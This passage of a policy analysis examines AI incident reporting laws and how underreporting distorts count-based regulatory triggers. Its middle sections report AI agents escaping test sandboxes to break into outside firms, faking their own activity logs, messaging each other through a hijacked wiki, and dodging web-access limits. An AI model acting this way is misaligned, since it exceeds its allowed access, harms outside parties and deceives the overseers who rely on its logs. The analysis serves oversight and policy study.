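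All these comparisons are loose. The surveys predate modern deepfakes, and the average loss in the FBI complaints was over $140,000, which people are probably more likely to report than a loss of $50. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI investment, while other victims never realized that the person on the video call was a deepfake. One database entry can also cover many victims. For example, an entry from November 2026 concerns a Taiwanese gang that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

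Measuring the share properly would require access to people or records that news reports don't cover. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are too private or too common to be reported one by one. A company can search its own conversations for signs of a particular danger, as OpenAI did to produce its 0.15% figure, but it can't tell from a conversation what the user did afterward.

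## What do AI incident reporting laws leave unreported?

AI companies hold records that journalists never see, and a few governments now require the largest developers to report some of what those records contain. These laws are new and cover few kinds of event. In 2026, several companies' AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems, sometimes during tests. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that none of these break-ins had clearly met the reporting threshold in any US state law by the end of November.

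### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest or most widespread cases | December 2027 at the earliest |
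| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| White House demand | AI developers | Federal officials | "Immediately" | October 2026 |

The EU Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office can fine a developer that breaches Article 55 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

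Article 73 covers systems in sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so the article will have little effect before December 2027. Under draft guidance summarized by Taylor Wessing (2025), an organization that uses such a system must tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. Providers will therefore depend on customers to notice harm and tell them about it, as makers of medical devices do. A provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. This will be difficult to establish when a harm has several possible causes.

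California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

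No general federal law requires US developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) list narrower duties that may apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data leaks.

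In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI developers to disclose incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But no reporting statute backs the demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

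The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) that month. It recommends notifying the government of "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. Hoefer points out that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance therefore covers far more than the state laws do, but companies don't have to follow it.

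### How many reports regulators have received

No regulator appears to have published how many reports it has received under any of these rules. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries from 2027. European Commission spokespeople have confirmed individual reports to journalists but have not given a total.

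Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

A published total would still be hard to interpret. If California announced that it had received no reports in 2026, that could mean that companies had concealed incidents or that nothing that happened had met the definition.

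### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena's analysis helps explain why. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three categories that require harm. That leaves the category for deception, which applies only if every part of its definition is met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish their task. The behavior must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met, because the test during which the breach happened was not designed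 to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether these conditions apply until someone has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to make an investigation possible. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, broader bill would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

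If the state's reading is right, the breach was out of scope, so OpenAI broke no reporting rule by not filing in California. Hospitals were likewise not required to report most of the harm they had recorded in HHS OIG's 2025 study.

Foo (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had found similar incidents, briefed the European Commission before going public. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta consider the answer unclear, because the breach arguably led to none of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

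The Act also may not cover models under test. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), covers both OpenAI and Anthropic.

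### Reports that may have been due

Two other cases involving OpenAI could be failures to report, but the law is too vague to say for certain.

In September 2026, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, it probably had nothing to report. The researchers' account, if correct, makes a stronger case for a report, though an attempted attack still might not have caused any of the outcomes in the Act.

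In the other case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the incident. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when it arrived. Both accounts seem to draw on the same remarks by the Commission, so one outlet probably misunderstood them.

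If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Developers have commercial reasons to read the definition of a serious incident narrowly, but Hennis also sees reasons to report in doubtful cases. Under the EU's Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, reporting an incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more.

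Until the Commission or a court settles the definition, an outsider can't calculate what share of reportable incidents OpenAI has reported.

### What developers found when they looked

Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed.

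Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so a reporting system that relied on victims would probably have missed these incidents.

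Anthropic then searched more widely and found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's first search had therefore missed one of the four break-ins it now knows about.

There is less evidence about other developers. Mission Local reports that Meta also disclosed unauthorized access to outside organizations after the Hugging Face breach. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. That isn't evidence that Google found the incident through a search like Anthropic's.

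In October, Anthropic published a review of less serious behavior, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. The company says the cases had minimal impact. In one case, described by Hoefer, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, Claude found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August.

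In another case, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Counting from the day Claude sent the tip, the delay was 81 days.

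| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into three organizations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Broke into other outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Sent the false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October |

Most of the delay in each case came before Anthropic knew what had happened, and deadlines that run from discovery can't shorten that period. Under California's 15-day rule, a developer that discovered a reportable January incident in August would still be on time if it filed within 15 days of discovering it.

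A strict deadline would help more in cases like the one in Australia. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI discovered an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### Could AI incidents be better reported than drug reactions?

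Developers are much better placed than doctors to find some incidents they missed at first, because a developer keeps its test records in one place and can search them again when it learns of a new danger. A doctor who overlooked a drug reaction two years ago is unlikely to go back through old patient files to find it.

Software can also detect some incidents before anyone decides to report them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. No one has to notice the event by chance, but someone at the company must still decide whether to tell a regulator.

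Regulators also have few companies to watch. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded that level when the law passed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A regulator could inspect all of these developers, whereas OSHA's rule on yearly injury summaries covered about 451,000 workplaces.

But records are useful only if they are accurate and someone outside the company can check them. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. OpenAI gave the researchers records covering 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

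Other AI harms may be reported even less often than drug reactions. Some happen in private conversations with chatbots, and others have no single cause. Tech Policy Press gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. The draft guidance on Article 73 assumes that a single system causes each incident, so each company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

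Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually have no record of how people use them. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models running on ordinary users' machines could power a computer worm. The worm's victims might report an attack, but no developer would have logs to search. Open-weight models can also be exempt from reporting laws. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's computing threshold, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

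Agents run by third parties create a similar problem. The state laws require the model's developer to report, but the business running the agent may be the only one that sees what it did. According to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

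The share of incidents that get reported is therefore likely to vary even more for AI than for drugs. Developers could probably report most cases in which their own models break out of a test, but harm to people who use someone else's agent may never be reported. The state laws currently exclude most of the incidents that developers are best able to find.

### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending the rules to many of these incidents. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

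Developers already have some of the information they would need to report near misses. Hennis notes that the EU's Code of Practice mentions near misses three times, including as possible grounds for reassessing a developer's safety measures. Companies that follow the Code therefore have reason to track near misses, but they don't have to report them because the EU AI Act doesn't mention them.

The case for covering internal use is that a company's most capable models are often ones it has not released. Arnold and Llerena add that developers may run these models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing what they can do. SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these assessments describe what might go wrong, so the state would not necessarily learn about incidents that had already happened.

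GovAI also proposes a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. Without this protection, companies may hesitate to report candidly because, as Hoefer explains, a useful report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. In November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

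As with pilots, the protection is most useful to a company that expects someone else to discover the incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and outsiders exposed the RubyGems case, so developers have some reason to expect discovery when their agents affect other organizations. They have much less reason to expect it when an agent breaks a rule inside the company. GovAI's other proposals would reduce this difference by requiring developers to preserve specified data and having independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

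GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned that the agent was OpenAI's only when OpenAI said so five days later. If victims could identify the developer, a regulator could check their complaints against the developer's reports. The remaining proposals would require developers to plan and carry out fixes and would spread the lessons across the industry.

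### The case for narrow duties

California's Office of Emergency Services defended the state's reporting threshold in a statement to Mission Local, saying the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. A broad reporting duty could make serious incidents harder to find among trivial ones. For example, a state office would learn little from a separate report each time a model used a link-shortening service to get around a limit. Britain's workplace regulator already receives thousands of reports a year that don't meet its criteria.

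Broad reporting duties could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic voluntarily searched 481 million transcripts. If each rule-breaking action it found had required a formal report and exposed it to a penalty, it would have had a reason to search more narrowly. Arnold and Llerena raise a related concern about rules that require companies to report what they find in their risk assessments. Without minimum standards for those assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing them badly or not at all.

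A narrow reporting duty is also easier to enforce. Regulators can check reports of deaths against death certificates, hospital records and court cases, as Britain does for fatal work accidents. They usually have no other records to check reports of near misses inside a company against. A duty limited to deaths and serious injuries might therefore lead to a higher and steadier share of those incidents being reported, at least where someone has recognized that AI was involved.

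The main objection to a narrow duty is that governments may learn little new from it. An incident that killed 50 people would be in the news within hours. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on whether it would change the government's understanding of the risks, and that a wide range of events can qualify if the reports are short. Their argument is more persuasive for early warning than for counting incidents, because a count of near misses depends heavily on how hard each company looks for them.

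To make reporting less of a burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple initial notice, followed by details once the company has dealt with the incident. They would also allow companies to combine less urgent events in anonymous periodic summaries. But summaries can hide the number of events, as they did for surgical staplers, unless each one includes a count.

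## What does underreporting do to a rule triggered by a count of incidents?

Suppose a law lets regulators restrict an AI product once they have received ten reports of serious harm. The amount of harm that occurs before the tenth report depends on *p*, the share of incidents that are reported. Regulators could estimate this amount with a standard statistical model, but they would need to know *p*, which nobody has measured for AI.

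### Why counts alone cannot reveal the reported share

The model has two steps: harmful events happen at random, and then people report some of them. The number of events in a period follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently of one another. Its mean is the harm rate per use, written λ, multiplied by the exposure, E. If each event has the same chance *p* of reaching the regulator, whatever happens to the others, the number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution:

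average number of events = λE

average number of reports = pλE

A count of reports can therefore be used to estimate the product of *p* and λ, but not either one separately. Suppose a regulator receives 6 reports per million uses. The true harm rate could be 12 events per million with *p* at 50%, 100 with *p* at 6%, or 600 with *p* at 1%. All three predict the same average and the same spread around it, so another ten years of reports wouldn't distinguish them. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that the data are always consistent with people having reported everything.

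Researchers can try to separate the two by adding some variables that predict harm and others that predict reporting. Brennan and colleagues simulated the simplest case, with one variable of each kind and 50 data points. The estimates were too noisy to show whether the second variable raised or lowered *p*, however strongly it affected reporting.

More data and better variables help, but the model usually also needs an outside estimate of *p*. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) models tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. It uses the speed of treatment as a sign of how well each region's surveillance worked. It sets the overall detection rate using the World Health Organization's estimates that the national system had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in three successive years. No comparable estimate exists for AI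 incidents.

The timing of reports can sometimes indicate how many are missing. With an infectious disease, this week's cases help to predict next week's, and missing reports weaken that relationship. But the estimate depends on having the right model of how cases carry over from one period to the next, as *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows, and nobody has such a model for AI incidents.

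Repeat reports are more promising. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses several residents' reports of the same incident to estimate how fast reports arrive. Suppose that after the first report of a pothole, further reports come in once every two weeks on average until the city repairs it. A similar pothole that lasts four weeks then has about a 14% chance of never being reported, so *p* is about 86%. This could work for AI harm that stays in public view, such as a deepfake video that many people see, but not for a private conversation with a chatbot, which usually has only one witness.

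### Three assumed shares for AI

The calculations below use 50%, 6% and 1% as values of *p*. Each value comes from a field where people report harm under conditions that some AI incidents share, not from measurements of AI reporting.

The 50% figure is for conspicuous incidents that a company has a legal duty to report. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, OSHA's former head thought that perhaps half or more of severe work injuries went unreported despite such a duty. Britain also estimates that about half of reportable injuries go unreported. Hospitals' own systems missed about half of the patient harm that HHS OIG found. The share of incidents that reaches a regulator may be lower than 50%, since the hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 recorded events that they had to report externally. But AI developers that search their own logs could report a larger share,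 especially if the law clearly covered cases in which a model breaks out of a test.

The 6% figure is the median reporting rate for drug reactions in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. It suits harm that a user or a professional might suspect an AI system of causing but has no duty to report, such as harm from bad medical advice. A similar share of consumer fraud victims, 4.8%, complain to an official body.

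The 1% figure comes from GAO's *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), which found that FDA had heard of less than 1% of the device problems that hospital staff described. Staff could report to FDA directly, but most of the reports they made outside the hospital went to manufacturers and distributors, and very few of those reached FDA. A report about an AI agent could take a similar route, from the victim to the business that runs the agent, then to the developer and then to the regulator. Reporting rates can be almost as low even for drugs, since van der Heijden and colleagues cite estimates that sometimes only 1 in 70 reactions was reported. For harm that victims don't recognize as harm, such as an unfair refusal of credit, *p* could be far below 1%.

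### How much harm precedes the tenth report

On average, regulators will receive the tenth report after 10 ÷ *p* events. Even with a fixed *p*, the tenth report may come early or late by chance, so the table also gives the range that the number of events would fall in 95% of the time.

| Assumed reported share | Average number of events by the tenth report | 95% range | Delay in doublings of harm |
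|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 13 to 30 | 1 |
| 6% | 167 | about 80 to 280 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 480 to 1,700 | 6.6 |

Whether these numbers are tolerable depends on the event. A legislature might accept 1,000 wrong orders by shopping agents before regulating the agents, but probably not 1,000 serious injuries. For medical devices, GAO considered 99% underreporting too high for any effective surveillance system.

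The last column assumes that harm doubles at a steady pace. With full reporting, the rule triggers when the total reaches 10 events. When only 6% of events are reported, the total has to grow from 10 to 167, which takes a little over four doublings. In general, the delay is log₂(1/*p*) doublings, where *p* is the share of events reported. The same delay applies to a rule that counts reports per year, because the yearly count doubles at the same pace as the total.

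Growth in chatbot use suggests how long a doubling might take. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users rose from about 34 million to 243 million in 23 months, doubling every eight months. If harm had grown at that pace, the trigger would come 8 months late if 50% of incidents were reported, 33 months late at 6% and 54 months late at 1%. They estimate that chatbots' bad responses about self-harm grew more slowly, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. At that pace, harm would double about every 16 months, and the delays would be 16 months, five and a half years and nine years.

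Slower growth thus makes the delay longer in years but doesn't change the number of events before the trigger. If harm stayed constant at 100 events a year, regulators would have ten reports after about 5 weeks if people reported every event, 10 weeks if they reported 50%, 20 months at 6% and ten years at 1%.

Harm can also stop growing before reports reach the trigger. The United States has 243 million weekly chatbot users, and another four doublings would bring that to about 4 billion, which is impossible. Harm could keep growing if people used chatbots more or if each use became more dangerous, but otherwise it would level off. If it levelled off at 100 events a year and *p* was 6%, regulators would get about 6 reports a year, and a rule that required ten in a single year might not take effect for a long time.

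These results give some support to both sides of the argument about waiting for evidence. If half of the harmful events of a given kind are reported, waiting for ten reports means that only about ten more events happen before the rule is triggered than under perfect reporting, and regulators learn what they are regulating. If 1% are reported, about 990 more happen. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for incidents that developers can see in their own records than for harm spread across millions of users.

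### What a lack of reports can rule out

If regulators have received no reports, the harm may still be considerable. The chance of getting no reports is *e* raised to the power of −pλE, which falls to 5% when the average number of reports is about 3. Zero reports are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average number of events of up to 3 ÷ *p*:

- 6 events if *p* is 50%
- 50 events if *p* is 6%
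- 300 events if *p* is 1%.

These limits apply to whatever period and group of users the regulator is watching. If 10,000 people tried a product in its first month, a limit of 300 events means that up to 3% of them could have been harmed. With 100 million users, the same limit means at most 3 in a million. A first month without reports is therefore poor evidence that a new product is safe, but a year without reports can be some evidence that a widely used product is safe, even if only a small share of incidents gets reported.

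The limits also assume that the regulator knows *p*. A regulator who assumed 50% when the truth was 1% would conclude that the average was at most 6 events when it could be 300.

### Why an unstable share does more damage than a low one

If *p* were 6% for every product in every year, regulators would receive reports of only about one in seventeen events. A product with twice as many events would still have about twice as many reports, and a rise in reports would mean a rise in harm. Legislators could allow for the missing reports by choosing a lower trigger, but they can't do that if *p* varies in ways they don't know about.

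*Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* estimates that the share of events reported rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after the cerivastatin warning letter. At those rates, a product with a steady 60 events a year would produce about 9 reports a year before the rise and 21 after it. If ten reports a year triggered a restriction, regulators would restrict the product after the rise even though it was no more dangerous than before.

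A fall in *p* is harder to spot because nothing seems to happen. As people get used to a product, they may stop reporting its familiar faults. This probably happened with the chickenpox vaccine. If the number of harmful events doubles while *p* halves, the number of reports stays the same.

If companies' incidents are reported at different rates, the company that causes more harm can have fewer reports. Suppose one firm's product causes 100 harmful events and 31% are reported, while another's causes 300 and 5% are reported. Those are roughly the estimated reporting rates for cerivastatin and atorvastatin, two drugs with the same side effect. The first firm would have 31 reports and the second 15. A trigger of 20 reports would lead to action against only the first firm, even though the second firm's product caused three times as many harmful events.

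Regulators might try to correct the count by dividing it by an estimate of *p*. If there are ten reports, an estimate of 6% gives 167 events. The middle half of the drug studies ranged from 2% to 18%, which gives anything from 56 to 500 events. The other half of the studies fell outside 2% to 18%, so even 56 to 500 is not a cautious estimate.

The uncertainty about *p* is separate from the chance variation that might produce eight or twelve reports instead of ten. Chance variation matters less as reports accumulate. With 1,000 reports, it would move the estimate by only about 6% in either direction, but because *p* is uncertain, those reports could still represent between about 5,600 and 50,000 events.

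### When one company's decision hides every case

All these calculations assume that each event has its own chance of being reported, independent of the others. Stoner and colleagues state this assumption for tuberculosis, where thousands of doctors and clinics decide separately. The assumption is much less plausible when a few companies hold most of the information. A developer's lawyers may decide that a whole class of incidents falls outside the law, and then the regulator hears of none of them.

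Companies in other industries have left out reports on this scale. US carmakers must send regulators the death and injury complaints they receive, as an early warning of defects. Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury incidents, according to the Department of Transportation, and agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum, for each of two series of reporting violations. Claims Journal's *Feds End Honda Probe for Failing to Report Deaths, Injuries* (2016) reports that Honda admitted learning of the omissions in 2011 but taking no action for three years.

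Whole workplaces can also be missing from injury data. GAO estimated that 459,000 US workplaces had to send OSHA an injury summary for 2018, and that employers sent one for 46% of them. The other workplaces, about 247,000, were missing from the data regardless of how many injuries they had.

Suppose each developer reports either all of its incidents or none, with a 50% chance of each. The average reported share is still 50%, but if one developer has 20 incidents, there is a 50% chance that regulators hear of none. If people reported each of the 20 independently, ten reports would be the most likely result, and the chance of none would be about one in a million.

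If each developer reports either all of its incidents or none, zero reports provide very little evidence about the amount of harm. With four developers that each have a 50% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them stay silent is 1 in 16, or 6%. Since that is above 5%, zero reports can't rule out any number of hidden incidents at 95% confidence, however large. With five developers the chance falls to 3%, so zero reports can set an upper limit. If each developer had only a 6% chance of reporting, setting a limit would take at least 49 developers. California's frontier AI law applied to only a few models when it passed, so its reports could easily depend on the decisions of fewer than 49 companies.

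Real developers are unlikely to be so all-or-nothing, and some incidents become public because victims notice them. But developers also influence one another. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other developers searched their records and reported incidents that had happened months earlier. A count of reports by date would show a burst of incidents that summer, but much of the increase would come from companies looking harder.

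### False and irrelevant reports

In the simplest version of the model, every report describes a real event, so regulators with ten reports know that at least ten events happened. Mistaken reports remove that guarantee. If F is the average number of reports that are mistaken, duplicated or about something else, then

average number of reports = pλE + F

A given number of false reports distorts the count more when *p* is low. Suppose a product causes 100 harmful events a year and also attracts 5 mistaken reports. If 50% of the events are reported, regulators get 55 reports, and 9% are mistaken. If 6% are reported, they get 11, and almost half are mistaken. If 1% are reported, they get 6, and only one describes a real event.

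A very widely used product can draw many such reports by coincidence. If an illness normally strikes 1 in 100,000 people a year, about 2,430 of 243 million chatbot users would get it each year even if chatbots had no effect on it. If 1% of those cases led to a report blaming a chatbot, regulators would receive about 24 reports a year, enough to set off a trigger of ten. Supporters of AI development have good reason to worry about such a trigger, because the most popular products would reach it first.

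Irrelevant reports can badly distort a trend, as reports of child sexual abuse material show. NCMEC, the US clearinghouse that receives these reports from technology companies and the public, counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. A rule triggered by a doubling of reports would have taken effect in both 2024 and 2025.

But 1.1 million of the reports in 2025 came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon had scanned its AI training data and found copies of images already known to the authorities. The images showed real children being abused and were not generated by AI. Earlier accounts of the increase, including one from NCMEC, omitted this. NCMEC also counted just over 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing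 AI-made material, and just over 30,000 of users trying to generate it.

Amazon's decision to scan its training data accounted for nearly three quarters of the national count in 2025. Without Amazon's reports, the total was still about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure. Some of that increase may reflect more abuse, but it's impossible to tell how much from the totals.

A regulator could avoid mistakes like this by reading the reports before acting on them, and a law could make the trigger start an investigation rather than a restriction. This takes staff, and GAO (1989) found that FDA's system for processing device reports could not handle the volume and types of reports it received. Screening can remove false reports but can't add events that nobody reported, so a rule with careful screening would take effect later than the same rule without it.

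### Count, rate and trend triggers compared

A trigger can depend on the number of reports, the number of reports per user, or the change in reports from one year to the next. The next table compares an example of each kind:

- The count trigger requires 10 reports in a year.
- The rate trigger requires 10 reports per million users in a year.
- The trend trigger requires twice as many reports as the year before.

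In the starting year, a product has a million users and causes 100 harmful events. The reported share is 6%, so there are 6 reports. Each row shows what happens the following year, ignoring random variation.

| What happens | Events | Reports | Reports per million users | Count trigger | Rate trigger | Trend trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 6 | 6 | No | No | No |
| Harm per user doubles | 200 | 12 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
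| The number of users doubles | 200 | 12 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publicity multiplies the reported share by 2.4 | 100 | 14 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm per user doubles and the reported share halves | 200 | 6 | 6 | No | No | No |
| Eight mistaken reports arrive | 100 | 14 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A different product causes a steady 300 events a year | 300 | 18 | 18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A different product has a steady 50,000 users and ten times the harm per user | 50 | 3 | 60 | No | Yes | No |

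All three triggers give the wrong result when publicity raises the share of incidents that get reported, and they miss a doubling of harm when that share falls by half. Changing the arithmetic doesn't fix either error, because all three use the same reports. The triggers differ in how they treat exposure and constant harm.

A count trigger responds to the total amount of reported harm. That makes sense if the law is meant to limit how many people get hurt, since 200 victims are worse than 100 even if the product has become no more dangerous. But a popular product can set off the trigger just because it has many users, while a product with few users can stay below the threshold even if it is very dangerous to them.

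A rate trigger corrects for a product's popularity, but it needs exposure figures, which are rarely available for AI harm. For scams and cyberattacks, the most informative denominator would be the number of attempts, which attackers don't disclose and victims often don't notice. A rate is also unstable when a product has few users. With 20,000 users, one report is equivalent to 50 per million, so a single mistaken report would set off the trigger in the table. Dividing by exposure also doesn't correct for *p*. If 6% of harmful events are reported, 10 reports per million users represent about 167 harmful events per million.

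Of the three triggers, only a trend trigger can work when regulators don't know *p*, as long as *p* stays the same. If 6% of events are reported in both years, the 6% cancels out when regulators divide one year's reports by the other's. Regulators could also compare one developer's trend with the rest of the industry's. Publicity about AI in general would then cancel out, as it would in an odds ratio, if it affected reporting about every developer equally, but publicity about one developer would still distort the comparison.

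A trend trigger misses harm that was high from the start. It also responds to growth in use unless regulators track the trend in the rate, which requires exposure figures. If it compares yearly totals, a spike that begins and ends within one year may barely show. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method of comparing periods.

Chance affects every trigger when the numbers are small. A product that averages 6 reports a year will reach 10 by chance about one year in twelve, and a product that averages 12 will fall short of 10 about one year in four. Chance affects trends more, because they compare two uncertain numbers. Suppose harm doubles from 200 events to 400 from one year to the next. If half the events are reported, reports rise from roughly 100 to 200, which chance could hardly explain. If 6% are reported, reports rise from about 12 to 24, and a split at least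 as uneven would occur about 7% of the time with no change in harm. If 1% are reported, reports rise from about 2 to 4, and a split at least as uneven would occur 69% of the time with no change in harm.

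## Can a trigger rule be designed to withstand underreporting?

A legislature that wants evidence before it regulates AI can wait for reports of harm or first require companies to produce better evidence. The two approaches lead to different trigger rules.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

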